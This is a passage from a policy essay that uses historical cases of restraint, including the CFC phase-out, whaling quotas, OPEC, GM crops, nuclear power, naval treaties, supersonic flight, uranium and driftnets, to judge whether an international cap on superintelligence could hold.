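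Parson traces the rival story to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, who suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough. Maxwell appears to have co-written that paper, but by 1997 he and Briscoe described DuPont's progress before the treaty as limited.

Dugoua tested this account with patent data. She compared the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group. When she instead weighted the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier trend, the estimated increase was about 135%.

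The timing of the patents is more informative than their number, because a company that already had a finished invention should have rushed to patent it once governments signed the treaty, before a competitor could. Dugoua instead found that patenting rose gradually over several years. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks, so they may have had a head start on a few technologies. Her estimates also include the effect of the stricter 1990 and 1992 agreements, so they don't show what the original treaty would have achieved by itself.

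Parson and Benedick make the stronger case, but the 1970s research still mattered. Chemists knew that a couple of dozen related compounds might work, so DuPont could estimate how long one would take to produce and what it would cost. Dugoua similarly reconciles her results with Barrett's theory by arguing that countries signed because they expected the cost to be low, and that the first cuts then pushed companies into research that made deeper cuts affordable. If she is right, governments do not need a finished substitute before they cap AI, but companies would need a believable idea of what they could sell instead.

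### Cheating, and a second phase-out

Nearly everyone complied with the CFC ban. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

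Scientists could detect this cheating because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world. An illegal training run needs chips and a lot of electricity, but it leaves nothing in the atmosphere that a distant monitoring station could detect.

HFCs, the other main family of replacements, do not damage ozone but do warm the climate. In October 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them by more than 80% over roughly three decades. Leading American producers supported the Kigali Amendment, partly because they had newer coolants to sell. The bargain that ended CFCs worked again, but it took decades to deal with the side effects of the first substitute. Today's AI, which some people propose as a safe alternative to superintelligence, could also cause problems they did not foresee.

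### When somebody else sells the substitute

Fossil fuel companies have much more to lose than DuPont did, because coal, oil and gas are their main products. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once. In his view, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol did none of these. Its target for industrialised countries was an average emissions cut of about 5% by 2008–12. The United States never ratified it, and developing countries took part because it required no cuts from them. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target, and it later withdrew.

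Trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's would be harder to use against carbon emissions. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making two identical steel beams may have produced very different emissions, depending on how each mill got its electricity.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each one choose its own target and imposing no penalty for missing it. The United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

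A lack of substitutes no longer explains the slow phase-out of fossil fuels, because solar panels and batteries have become cheap. DuPont could sell the replacement for CFCs to many of the same customers, but an oil company with valuable reserves gains nothing when a Chinese manufacturer sells another solar panel.

European carmakers fall between DuPont and the oil companies. They can make electric cars, but their expertise in engines is worth less there, and Chinese competitors often make electric cars more cheaply. In 2023 the European Union adopted a rule that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which in practice would end sales of new petrol and diesel models. Carmakers complained that demand for electric cars was growing too slowly, and the German and Italian governments pressed for changes. In 2025 the EU gave carmakers three years instead of one to meet an interim target.

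On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 requirement from a 100% cut in new cars' CO2 emissions to a 90% cut. Carmakers could offset the remaining 10% through low-carbon European steel and cleaner fuels, so some hybrids and combustion-engine cars could stay on sale. The original requirement remains law unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to change it. Volvo and some other companies that had committed to electric cars had urged the EU to keep the deadline, much as DuPont came to favour a faster phase-out of CFCs.

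Members of the Montreal Protocol moved the CFC phase-out date earlier at each revision, as substitutes improved and the science became more alarming. The EU, by contrast, began softening its car rules ten years before the deadline. Substitutes existed in both cases, but DuPont expected to lead the market for CFC substitutes, while many European carmakers feared losing the market for electric cars.

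### Which conditions would carry over to AI?

The treaty's accounting method would transfer fairly well to AI chips. Production plus imports minus exports would show how many new chips each country acquired, and very few factories make the most advanced ones. But most CFCs eventually escape into the air, so factories had to keep making more, while a chip can work for years. Inspectors would therefore also have to track existing chips and check how their owners used them.

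Trade pressure could be stronger for AI than it was for CFCs. Many countries could make CFCs, but a country cut off from advanced chips could not easily make its own. China is the exception because it already makes AI chips. Threatening to cut off supplies might persuade smaller countries to join a treaty, but it would not persuade China, whose participation matters most after that of the United States.

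AI companies' finances are much less favourable to a ban than DuPont's were to the CFC phase-out. CFCs were a small, stagnant part of DuPont's business, while data centre products account for 93% of Nvidia's revenue and their sales have been growing very quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI. Google and Microsoft are more like DuPont, since they could rely on advertising and ordinary software if AI stopped improving. They might even welcome a rule that held back younger competitors. But both are investing heavily in AI, partly because they fear that a rival's AI could displace their older businesses.

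The state of the science when governments signed the CFC treaty partly supports advocates of a superintelligence ban. Nobody had yet shown that the ozone layer was thinning worldwide, and most scientists regarded the hole over Antarctica as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Benedick describes the treaty as preventive action against a speculative danger. He points out that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level before the ozone suddenly collapsed. If AI has a similar threshold, years of safely using less capable models would be little evidence that models beyond it are safe.

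But the 1987 treaty only halved production. Countries agreed to end production after scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and linked it to CFCs, and they still had time to act because the layer could recover. Advocates of a superintelligence ban want a full prohibition before any comparable measurement exists, and they think the first clear evidence could arrive too late. The United States would also have gained a good deal from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence on its own would still be exposed to one built elsewhere.

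### Could today's AI be the substitute?

Narrower AI could probably meet customers' needs under a ban on superintelligence. The CFC ban forced people to redesign or replace equipment, but a superintelligence ban need not take away anything customers already use. A hospital that uses AI to read scans wants it to make fewer mistakes and doesn't need it to outperform humans at everything else. A law firm wants a system that never invents a court case. A reader commenting on *What does it take to ban a thing?* suggested that narrow AI might produce more benefits than people could absorb for a generation, which would make even a small risk from more general systems seem unnecessary.

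Dugoua's results give this argument some support, because they suggest that a binding limit can redirect research. AI companies that could not build a more capable general model might instead spend the money on reducing errors, cutting running costs or designing tools for particular professions. Forecasts made before a limit would then underestimate how good the permitted products could become. For the same reason, the CFC phase-out cost less than officially estimated.

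AI companies would still find their substitute much less attractive than DuPont found its replacements for CFCs. DuPont expected to move from a cheap commodity that many firms could make to specialised chemicals that few could. A cap would move the leading AI developers towards a product that many firms could make, because slower competitors would catch up with them.

The useful part of AI is also hard to separate from the dangerous part. Chlorine made CFCs harmful to ozone, so chemists looked for similar molecules with less chlorine or none, and they could measure the improvement. HCFC-123, for example, does less than 2% as much damage to ozone as the CFC it was meant to help replace. Nobody can measure a model's contribution to superintelligence in a comparable way. Customers want reliability most, but an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes can also complete longer tasks without supervision,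 including AI research. Another reader of the forum post doubted that any clear line separates narrow from general AI, and expected companies to find excuses for crossing it.

The Montreal Protocol also left chemists free to look for better products, and that freedom made the search for CFC substitutes productive. MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as compute, so AI companies would lose some of that freedom.

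Companies that build products on other firms' models, and developers a year or two behind the leaders, probably have the most to gain from selling today's AI under a cap. They might support one for the same commercial reasons that DuPont supported the phase-out of CFCs. But DuPont was the largest CFC producer, while these companies would have to win the argument against the largest AI developers.

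## How have moratoria and output caps on profitable activities fared?

Governments have held back some lucrative technologies for decades, usually by withholding permission for new products. Quotas on producers have been much less successful. OPEC members routinely exceed their oil quotas, an international cap on tin collapsed in 1985, and the Antarctic whaling quotas were too high to protect the whales. The later ban on commercial whaling has lasted 40 years, but the industry was already small and shrinking when the ban began.

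### Three kinds of moratorium

Herzog and Parson, cited earlier on Antarctic mining, compared twelve moratoria and sorted them by purpose. Some are meant to manage a risk by suspending an activity while people find out how dangerous it is and write safety rules. In July 1974 a committee of eminent biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Everyone complied, although some thought the danger exaggerated. Seven months later a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Most biotechnology firms later followed the official guidelines voluntarily, partly to avoid the stricter laws that Congress was considering.

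Flu researchers similarly stopped work for about a year in 2012, after two laboratories had made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. Critics complained that the researchers spent the year justifying themselves to one another. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014. Herzog and Parson conclude that a risk-management moratorium must allow research on the risk, and that the conditions for ending it must be strict enough for outsiders to trust the result.

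Other moratoria arise from a conflict of principle. Opponents think the activity is wrong in itself, so evidence of safety doesn't satisfy them. The people who carry it out never support the pause, so an outside authority has to impose it. Such a moratorium can still become a ban. In 1983, countries agreed to suspend the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. An expert panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm, but the countries banned dumping anyway in 1993. Britain had planned to ignore the moratorium until its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste.

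Countries also use moratoria to help them negotiate. They agree not to do something tempting that could wreck the talks, such as testing nuclear weapons or drilling in disputed seabed. These moratoria work if the terms are even-handed enough for everyone to comply and the pause lasts until the parties reach a deal.

The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence is mostly of the risk-management type, because it would end once scientists agreed the technology was safe and the public wanted it. Biologists in the 1970s could study the risk of a leak without doing the dangerous experiments. Herzog and Parson expected more trouble with climate engineering, because small trials differ from large ones only in degree and reveal only part of their danger. AI probably has the same problem. If researchers can learn how a more capable model behaves only by training it, a moratorium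 that allows the necessary research also allows some of what it was meant to stop.

Companies already had a product on the market in only two of the twelve cases, whaling and genetically modified crops. The study is therefore more useful for designing a moratorium than for judging whether one could restrain a rich industry.

### Whaling quotas

Whaling companies capped their own output before governments did. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* reports that the number of factory ships in the Antarctic rose from 17 in the 1927/28 season to 41 three years later. Oil production rose from nearly a million barrels to 3.6 million, and the price collapsed. The Norwegian and British companies, which had almost all the business, agreed to give each expedition a quota that it could sell. Production stayed at or below 2.5 million barrels until 1937.

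The agreement had broken down well before then. Unilever, which produced whale oil and dominated the trade in it, broke with the other producers, and Germany and Japan built their own fleets. In 1937/38 whalers killed 46,000 whales, more than in the season that had prompted the cap.

The companies had counted their catch in blue whale units, based on how much oil each species yielded:

1 unit = 1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpbacks = 6 sei whales

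Governments kept this unit when they set up the International Whaling Commission under a convention signed in 1946. They limited the factory fleets in the Antarctic to 16,000 units a year, which could mean 16,000 blue whales, 96,000 sei whales or an equivalent mixture. When blue whales became scarce, the fleets could fill most of the quota with smaller species and still kill every blue whale they met. A quota for each species would have prevented this, but the commission did not adopt one for the Antarctic until 1972.

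The limit was also too high. Three scientists had chosen 16,000 without knowing how many whales there were, and the Norwegian delegate who proposed it later admitted it was "just a bit too much". Reducing it took a three-quarters majority, and a country could still exempt itself by objecting within 90 days or by leaving the commission. The convention forbade the commission to divide the total among countries or ships, so each fleet had a reason to catch as much as it could before the season closed. From 1958 the whaling countries negotiated national shares among themselves, with mixed results.

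Inspection was weak too. Until the 1972/73 season, the inspectors on each factory ship worked for the government whose flag the ship flew. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its former whaling scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed nearly 180,000 whales without reporting them.

Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, note that after 1962 the Antarctic fleets consistently caught less than their quota, which was too high to restrain them. They also modelled catches from the early 1950s to the 1970s statistically, and found that catches depended mainly on the number of whales left and the incomes of the whaling nations, while regulation had very little effect. As people grew richer, they bought more whale products at first, then began to want the whales left alone.

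### The whaling moratorium

Countries that did not hunt whales joined the International Whaling Commission during the 1970s and early 1980s until they outnumbered those that did. In 1982 the members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. Two more votes against would have defeated the proposal. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season in the Antarctic and 1986 for coastal whaling, and promised a review by 1990.

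Most countries complied, but three found ways round the ban.

- Norway objected, so the moratorium does not bind it. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and now allows its whalers more than 1,000 minke whales a year, although they have recently caught less than half of that, according to IFAW's *Commercial Whaling Opposition*.
- Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection with effect from the 1987/88 season, according to WWF. The United States had threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, which were worth far more than whaling. Japan then killed thousands of whales under an exemption for scientific research and sold the meat. Australia won a case against its Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice in 2014. Japan left the commission in 2019, gave up the Antarctic and went back to commercial whaling in its own waters.
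- Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, which some other members consider invalid. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006. In June 2024 it issued a permit for 128 fin whales to a single company, Hvalur, according to Common Dreams.

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by these three countries since 1986. That is fewer than the 66,026 that whalers worldwide caught in the 1961/62 season, at the industry's peak. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* puts the annual catch at 6,718 in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023. The catch had fallen by about 90% by the moratorium's first year, although the ban explains some of the last part of that fall.

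Whaling was not a thriving industry by 1982. Vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in soap and margarine. Britain and Norway had abandoned the Antarctic in the 1960s, leaving Japan and the Soviet Union with the only factory fleets there. According to *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S*, the International Whaling Commission had already banned these fleets from hunting the large species, and the much smaller minke was the only commercial target left in the Antarctic. Japan still had a market for the meat, but companies that could no longer catch large whales had little to lose from a moratorium.

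People disagree about how much the moratorium achieved. Clare Perry, an adviser at the Environmental Investigation Agency, said in Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) that it "literally saved the great whales from extinction". Schneider and Pearce think whaling would have declined sharply anyway. But their statistical model stops in the 1970s, so it tests the quotas and provides little evidence about the moratorium. The moratorium's main effect may have been to stop the industry from reviving as the whales recovered.

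The whaling countries were promised a review of the moratorium. In 1990 the whaling commission's scientists reported that whalers could safely hunt some stocks, and by 1994 they had produced a cautious method for setting quotas, but the commission kept the limits at zero. Raising them takes a three-quarters majority, just as lowering them did, and many members now oppose whaling on principle. An AI company asked to accept a pause could reasonably doubt that the moratorium would end when the scientists were satisfied.

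### Oil and tin

Oil producers limit output to raise their own income, so they should find it easier to keep to a cap than AI companies, which would have less to sell under a superintelligence ban. But each producer also gains by exceeding its share of the cap.

Suppose ten producers each spend $10 to produce a barrel. The price per barrel is $110, minus $1 for every ten barrels they sell in total. They agree to sell 50 barrels each.

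| What the producers do | Price | Profit of producer A | Profit of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sell 50 barrels | $60 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| A sells 60, the others 50 | $59 | $2,940 | $2,450 |
| All sell 60 barrels | $50 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

Cheating earns A an extra $440 and costs the other nine producers a combined $450. If they all copy A, everyone earns less than under the quota. But a producer that went back to 50 barrels alone would earn less still, only $2,050, so none of them wants to be first. An AI company could have an even stronger incentive to secretly exceed a capability cap, because it could take customers from every rival that complied.

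OPEC has set quotas for its members since 1982. Jeff Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) found that members produced more than their quotas 96% of the time. Belonging to OPEC also made no measurable difference to how much oil a country produced, so the quotas seem to have mostly followed what members wanted to pump anyway. Members complied much better in 2020, but the pandemic had already destroyed much of the demand for oil.

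For several years Saudi Arabia made up for other OPEC members' cheating by cutting its own production, from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 3 million in mid-1985. Then it gave up and raised output again, and the price of oil fell by more than half. Members can also leave, as Angola did at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

Oil quotas worked better inside one country. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, limited production from the early 1930s until 1972. Well owners had just as much reason to cheat, but they could not opt out of state law, and in 1935 Congress banned interstate trade in oil produced above a state's limits.

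The International Tin Agreement, which began in 1956, included the main consuming countries as well as producers. A manager bought tin when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive, and the producers restricted exports when this was not enough. In the early 1980s they cut exports by nearly 40% to hold up the price. That encouraged Brazil, which had not joined, to open new mines, while drinks companies switched to aluminium cans. The manager kept buying tin on credit until the money ran out on 24 October 1985. The tin council owed about £900 million, and the price roughly halved within months.

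Tin producers who kept to the agreement were paying to support a price that helped Brazil, which had not joined, to expand. An AI cap that left out a capable country would have a similar weakness. Customers who wanted a stronger model than the cap allowed would pay well for it, and that country would be the only legal supplier.

### GM crops in Europe

Companies developed GM crops in the 1980s and were selling them widely by the late 1990s, mainly in the Americas. Under European law, a company needed approval before it could sell a new variety. In June 1999 twelve EU governments, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend new ones until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, tracing and labelling. The EU had already approved nothing since the previous autumn. It never admitted to having a moratorium, and when the United States and other exporters complained to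 the World Trade Organization (WTO), it called the delays the "reasonable attitude of a prudent government". A WTO panel ruled against the EU in 2006.

The pause ended in 2004, but few approvals for growing GM crops followed, and individual countries kept blocking the crops. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, and a year later Monsanto, the American market leader, withdrew most of its applications to sell seed for planting in Europe.

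Harrison counts this among the cases in which activists overcame corporate interests. That seems right, since seed companies and exporting countries lobbied hard and lost. The activists were also lucky that the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had destroyed trust in the food industry and that some European farmers feared competition from GM crops. Herzog and Parson add that multiple scientific reviews found GM crops about as safe as conventional ones, so a government can hold back a technology for years without strong evidence of danger.

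But Europeans gave up very little by restricting GM crops. Farmers could still buy ordinary seed, and they imported GM soya to feed their animals. The seed companies lost the European market but kept their others. A superintelligence ban that covered only Europe would achieve almost nothing, because a dangerous system built in America or China would threaten Europe too.

### The American nuclear slowdown

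In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Utilities finished many of the reactors they had already begun building, but no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, when one did at Vogtle in Georgia.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the 45-year halt in new US nuclear plants after 1978 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its rules until new plants were no longer worth building. The article uses this case to argue against the view that stopping AI would require a police state or condemn humanity to decline. Ordinary regulators halted one industry, without the war or economic collapse that someone told of the halt in 1978 might have expected. The rest of the economy kept growing, and American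 output roughly tripled in real terms over those years.

The economic part of this argument is convincing, and it also holds for GM crops, since European living standards hardly depended on them. It's less clear that regulators stopped a lucrative nuclear industry. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work only in 1975. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made it ruinous to borrow for a project that took a decade. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished reactors. New rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 added to the delays and costs, but by then investors already had good reasons to stop.

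France built most of its reactors in the same period, and China has built dozens since. AI Impacts replies that the American slowdown held back research elsewhere, because countries are still building reactor types designed before 1970. It argues more broadly that inventing is harder than copying, so regulation in the leading country can delay everyone. This effect would help a superintelligence ban if American companies were far ahead, but Chinese developers are close enough that they might need only a little more time.

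The nuclear case fits a capability cap well in one respect, since existing reactors kept running and made money for their owners, who could benefit from a shortage of new competitors. Today's AI models could also keep running and making money under a cap, although their owners would lose the growth that investors have paid for.

### What went with success?

The table puts the six cases side by side. "Exit" means a legal way for a country or company to escape the restraint.

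| Case | Profits at the time | Producers | Substitutes | Monitoring | Exit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whale quotas | High at first | About five countries | Vegetable oils | Each fleet's own government | Object or leave | 1946–72, but set too high |
| Whaling moratorium | Low | A few countries | Vegetable oils, other meat | Mostly national reports | Object or leave | 40 years so far, with three holdouts |
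| OPEC quotas | Very high | About a dozen countries | Few in the short run | Outside estimates of output | Leave | Since 1982, usually exceeded |
| Tin agreement | High while the price held | Six exporting members by the end | Aluminium, plastics | Export records | Stay out or leave | 1956–85 |
| EU pause on GM crops | High in the Americas, small in Europe | A few large seed companies | Ordinary seed | Approval before sale | None within the EU | Nearly six years, then few approvals |
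| US nuclear slowdown | Poor for new plants | Four reactor makers, many utilities | Coal and gas | Licences and resident inspectors | None within the US | About 35 years without a new start |

Restraint was unreliable even with few producers. The whale quotas failed with about five whaling countries, and the tin agreement failed with six exporters. Substitutes helped governments to refuse GM crops and reactors, because voters hardly noticed the loss. But they hurt the tin producers, whose customers switched when the price rose. Substitutes help a ban because they make the product easier to give up, and a ban does not depend on keeping the product's price high.

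Exit rights seem more important. Countries could object to the whaling moratorium or leave OPEC, but a seed company could not opt out of European law. Texas got much better compliance than OPEC, although both were limiting oil output. An AI treaty would have to bind governments, which can usually withdraw, but each government could then bind its own companies with ordinary licences.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. Six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but there are only six cases, two of them about the same animals. The cases are also well known because something dramatic happened in them, so they are a poor guide to how often restraint fails. In both of the clearest successes, on GM crops and reactors, the restrained companies needed a licence, customers had good substitutes and other countries continued the restricted activity, so it is impossible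 to tell from these two cases which factor mattered most.

The likeliest explanation for why some limits held better than others, though a tentative one, is who had to act. A company that wanted to plant a new crop or build a reactor needed official approval, so it lost out if officials delayed. The whaling moratorium has lasted for a similar reason, since it stays in force unless three-quarters of the members vote to change it. Under the old whale quotas, delay favoured the whalers because the limit stayed too high until enough countries agreed to cut it. A fixed compute threshold for AI would have the same weakness, since it would loosen with every year of delay. Requiring approval for each more capable model would instead put the burden of delay on the companies.

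## Has a thriving industry ever been forbidden to exceed a performance limit?

Governments have set performance limits on several thriving industries, and the limits lasted longest where customers had little use for products that exceeded them. Ordinary power stations don't need highly enriched uranium, and people who buy fish don't need it caught in longer nets. But navies wanted bigger battleships, and Chinese companies wanted faster AI chips. In both cases, producers built up to the limit and improved whatever it didn't restrict, and the limit did not last. AI looks more like chips than like uranium, because customers keep finding uses for more capable models.

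### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build larger battleships. They ended the race in February 1922 by signing the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The text, published as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each new battleship or battlecruiser to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also capped the total weight of these ships in each navy at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not start building new ones for ten years. In 1930 the three largest navies extended the pause to the end of 1936.

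Ships above the limit were already on order. The United States was building six battleships of 43,200 tons, and Britain had ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons. The two governments cancelled all ten. According to a U.S. Navy history, most of the signatories also scrapped many older ships because their fleets exceeded the new totals.

The cancellations hurt shipyards. William Cramp & Sons, which had built warships in Philadelphia for decades, closed in 1927. Several British yards closed too, although a slump in merchant orders was probably at least as much to blame. Three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the 1927 Geneva naval conference, where he worked against a deal to limit cruisers. The talks failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree. The public learned of the payments when Shearer sued the companies for more than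 $250,000 in unpaid fees.

Cruisers had become the main area of competition because the Washington treaty hardly restricted them. Britain thought it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, the negotiators gave up on limiting the number of cruisers and only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. They based these figures on a class of cruiser that Britain already had. The maximum then became the standard, and the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that no navy was willing to build a smaller cruiser.

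Diplomats spent years closing such gaps. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* capped the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so Japan and the United States designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches instead. The treaty also set rules for aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which the Washington treaty had not counted. Each country had already turned two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into large carriers, as the Washington treaty allowed, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the next war.

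A member could end the Washington treaty by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan resented its lower allowance and gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty expired on 31 December 1936. Japanese designers had begun work on the battleship *Yamato* while the limit still applied. It was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed and carried 18-inch guns. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) warns that developers who expected an AI treaty with a fixed end date to lapse could similarly use its final years to prepare for larger training runs.

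The battleship limit still held for about 14 years, against the wishes of many admirals and shipbuilders, partly because the only customers were the governments that had signed it. Each of them wanted bigger ships largely because the others were building them, so a limit on everyone saved money without making anyone much weaker. Some demand for AI is similar, since armies and rival companies want better models than their opponents have. But a company that uses a model to write software gains from a better one whatever its competitors use.

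### Supersonic airliners

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. At those speeds an aircraft creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), officials objected to the boom rather than the speed itself. They limited speed because researchers could not tell them how loud a boom the public would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control one. They exempted authorised research flights, partly so that manufacturers could one day demonstrate a quieter aircraft.

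Aviation was thriving in 1973, but no airline was yet flying passengers faster than sound. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the Anglo-French Concorde two months before the FAA issued its ban. They could anticipate the ban, which officials had proposed in 1970, but Concorde was also expensive to run and had a short range. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. They flew it mainly across the Atlantic, where its sonic boom disturbed few people, and retired it in 2003.

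The legal speed limit did little harm to the makers of ordinary airliners. Their aircraft cruise at about 85% of the speed of sound because drag and fuel use rise steeply closer to it. If the law had been holding them back, they would presumably have built aircraft that cruised just under the limit, at Mach 0.99.

Demand has since revived a little. Several airlines have placed orders or options with Boom Supersonic, an American company whose test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until July 2026. The proposal would let an aircraft fly at any speed as long as its boom raises the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds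 per square foot. Concorde's boom was about eighteen times that limit.

The ban was still in force on 25 August 2026, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). The FAA hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027. Congress may require repeal itself, since the House of Representatives passed a bill in March that would mandate it within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July. But the industry is still small, and the only savings the FAA could quantify were $2.4 million in paperwork for flight permits.

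The speed limit was a proxy for noise, as the compute thresholds in draft AI agreements are for capability. Engineers learned to fly faster than sound without the boom reaching the ground, which made the speed limit stricter than the public needed. Officials could therefore leave it unchanged for fifty years and inconvenience only a few manufacturers. Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect on a fixed compute limit, making it too lax.

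### Uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and regulators have traditionally licensed commercial plants to enrich uranium only up to about 5%. The International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above, and weapon designers prefer about 90%.

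An ordinary nuclear power station has no use for uranium enriched far above 5%. Its core, safety systems and fuel storage were designed for low enrichment, and richer fuel costs more to make. Some operators would like to use fuel enriched to between 5% and 10% so that they can refuel less often. Several new reactor designs need up to 19.75%, which their designers chose to stay just below the 20% line. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to exceed 5%, but almost none to exceed 20%.

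A few civilian users did once want highly enriched uranium. Many research reactors ran on weapons-grade fuel, and in 1978 the United States began a programme to convert them. Scientists developed denser fuels that let most of these reactors do the same work with uranium enriched to less than 20%. The programme and its successors have converted or confirmed the closure of more than 100 reactors and related facilities. Navies are the main exception. American submarines use uranium enriched to more than 90%, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid.

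Reactor fuel is closer to a bomb than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The table compares the effort needed to enrich natural uranium to three levels, assuming that each product contains 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the plant's waste is 0.3% uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Uranium produced | Separative work units | Share of the effort to reach 90% |
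|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 kg | 130 | 67% |
| 20% | 4.5 kg | 172 | 89% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 | 100% |

A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. This is why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added other limits to its 3.67% cap on enrichment. Iran could stockpile only 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and could use only 5,060 centrifuges to enrich it. MIRI's draft AI treaty similarly limits the further training of existing models as well as the size of new training runs.

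The Iran deal broke down after the United States left it in 2018. Iran passed the 3.67% enrichment limit in July 2019 and reached 60% in April 2021. International inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. No power company wanted to buy this uranium, but the Iranian government wanted it as a bargaining counter, a step towards a weapon, or both. Weak commercial demand makes a limit easy for companies to accept, but it doesn't restrain a government with its own reasons to exceed the limit.

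### Driftnets

In the 1980s boats from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea caught squid and tuna in the Pacific with drifting nylon nets that hung like curtains near the surface. The nets could be 48 kilometres long or more, according to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989), and they also killed dolphins, turtles and seabirds. South Pacific countries banned nets longer than 2.5 kilometres from their waters, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The United States and other governments later used the same length to define a large driftnet.

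In December 1991 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on large driftnets throughout the high seas, to take full effect by the end of 1992. Fleets in the South Pacific had already stopped using them, ahead of an earlier deadline the Assembly had set for that region (UN General Assembly, 1991). Assembly resolutions don't bind governments, so the moratorium depended partly on American threats to refuse fish imports and close ports to offending fleets.

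Compliance was incomplete. The General Assembly was still urging governments to implement the moratorium in full in its resolution *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing* (1996). The European Union had its own 2.5-kilometre limit on driftnets, but some Italian swordfish boats used much longer ones, and officials struggled to check net lengths at sea. From 2002 the EU banned driftnets of any length for tuna, swordfish and similar species.

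The high-seas moratorium has nevertheless lasted more than thirty years, with little pressure to lift it. It restricts a tool rather than the product, so boats could switch to baited lines, hooks or other kinds of net, and shoppers could still buy tuna and squid.

A compute cap also restricts a tool. The driftnet ban was meant to protect dolphins, so it could succeed even if fishers caught just as many fish by other methods. But a compute cap would fail if developers found a way to build equally capable models with less compute.

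### AI chips for China

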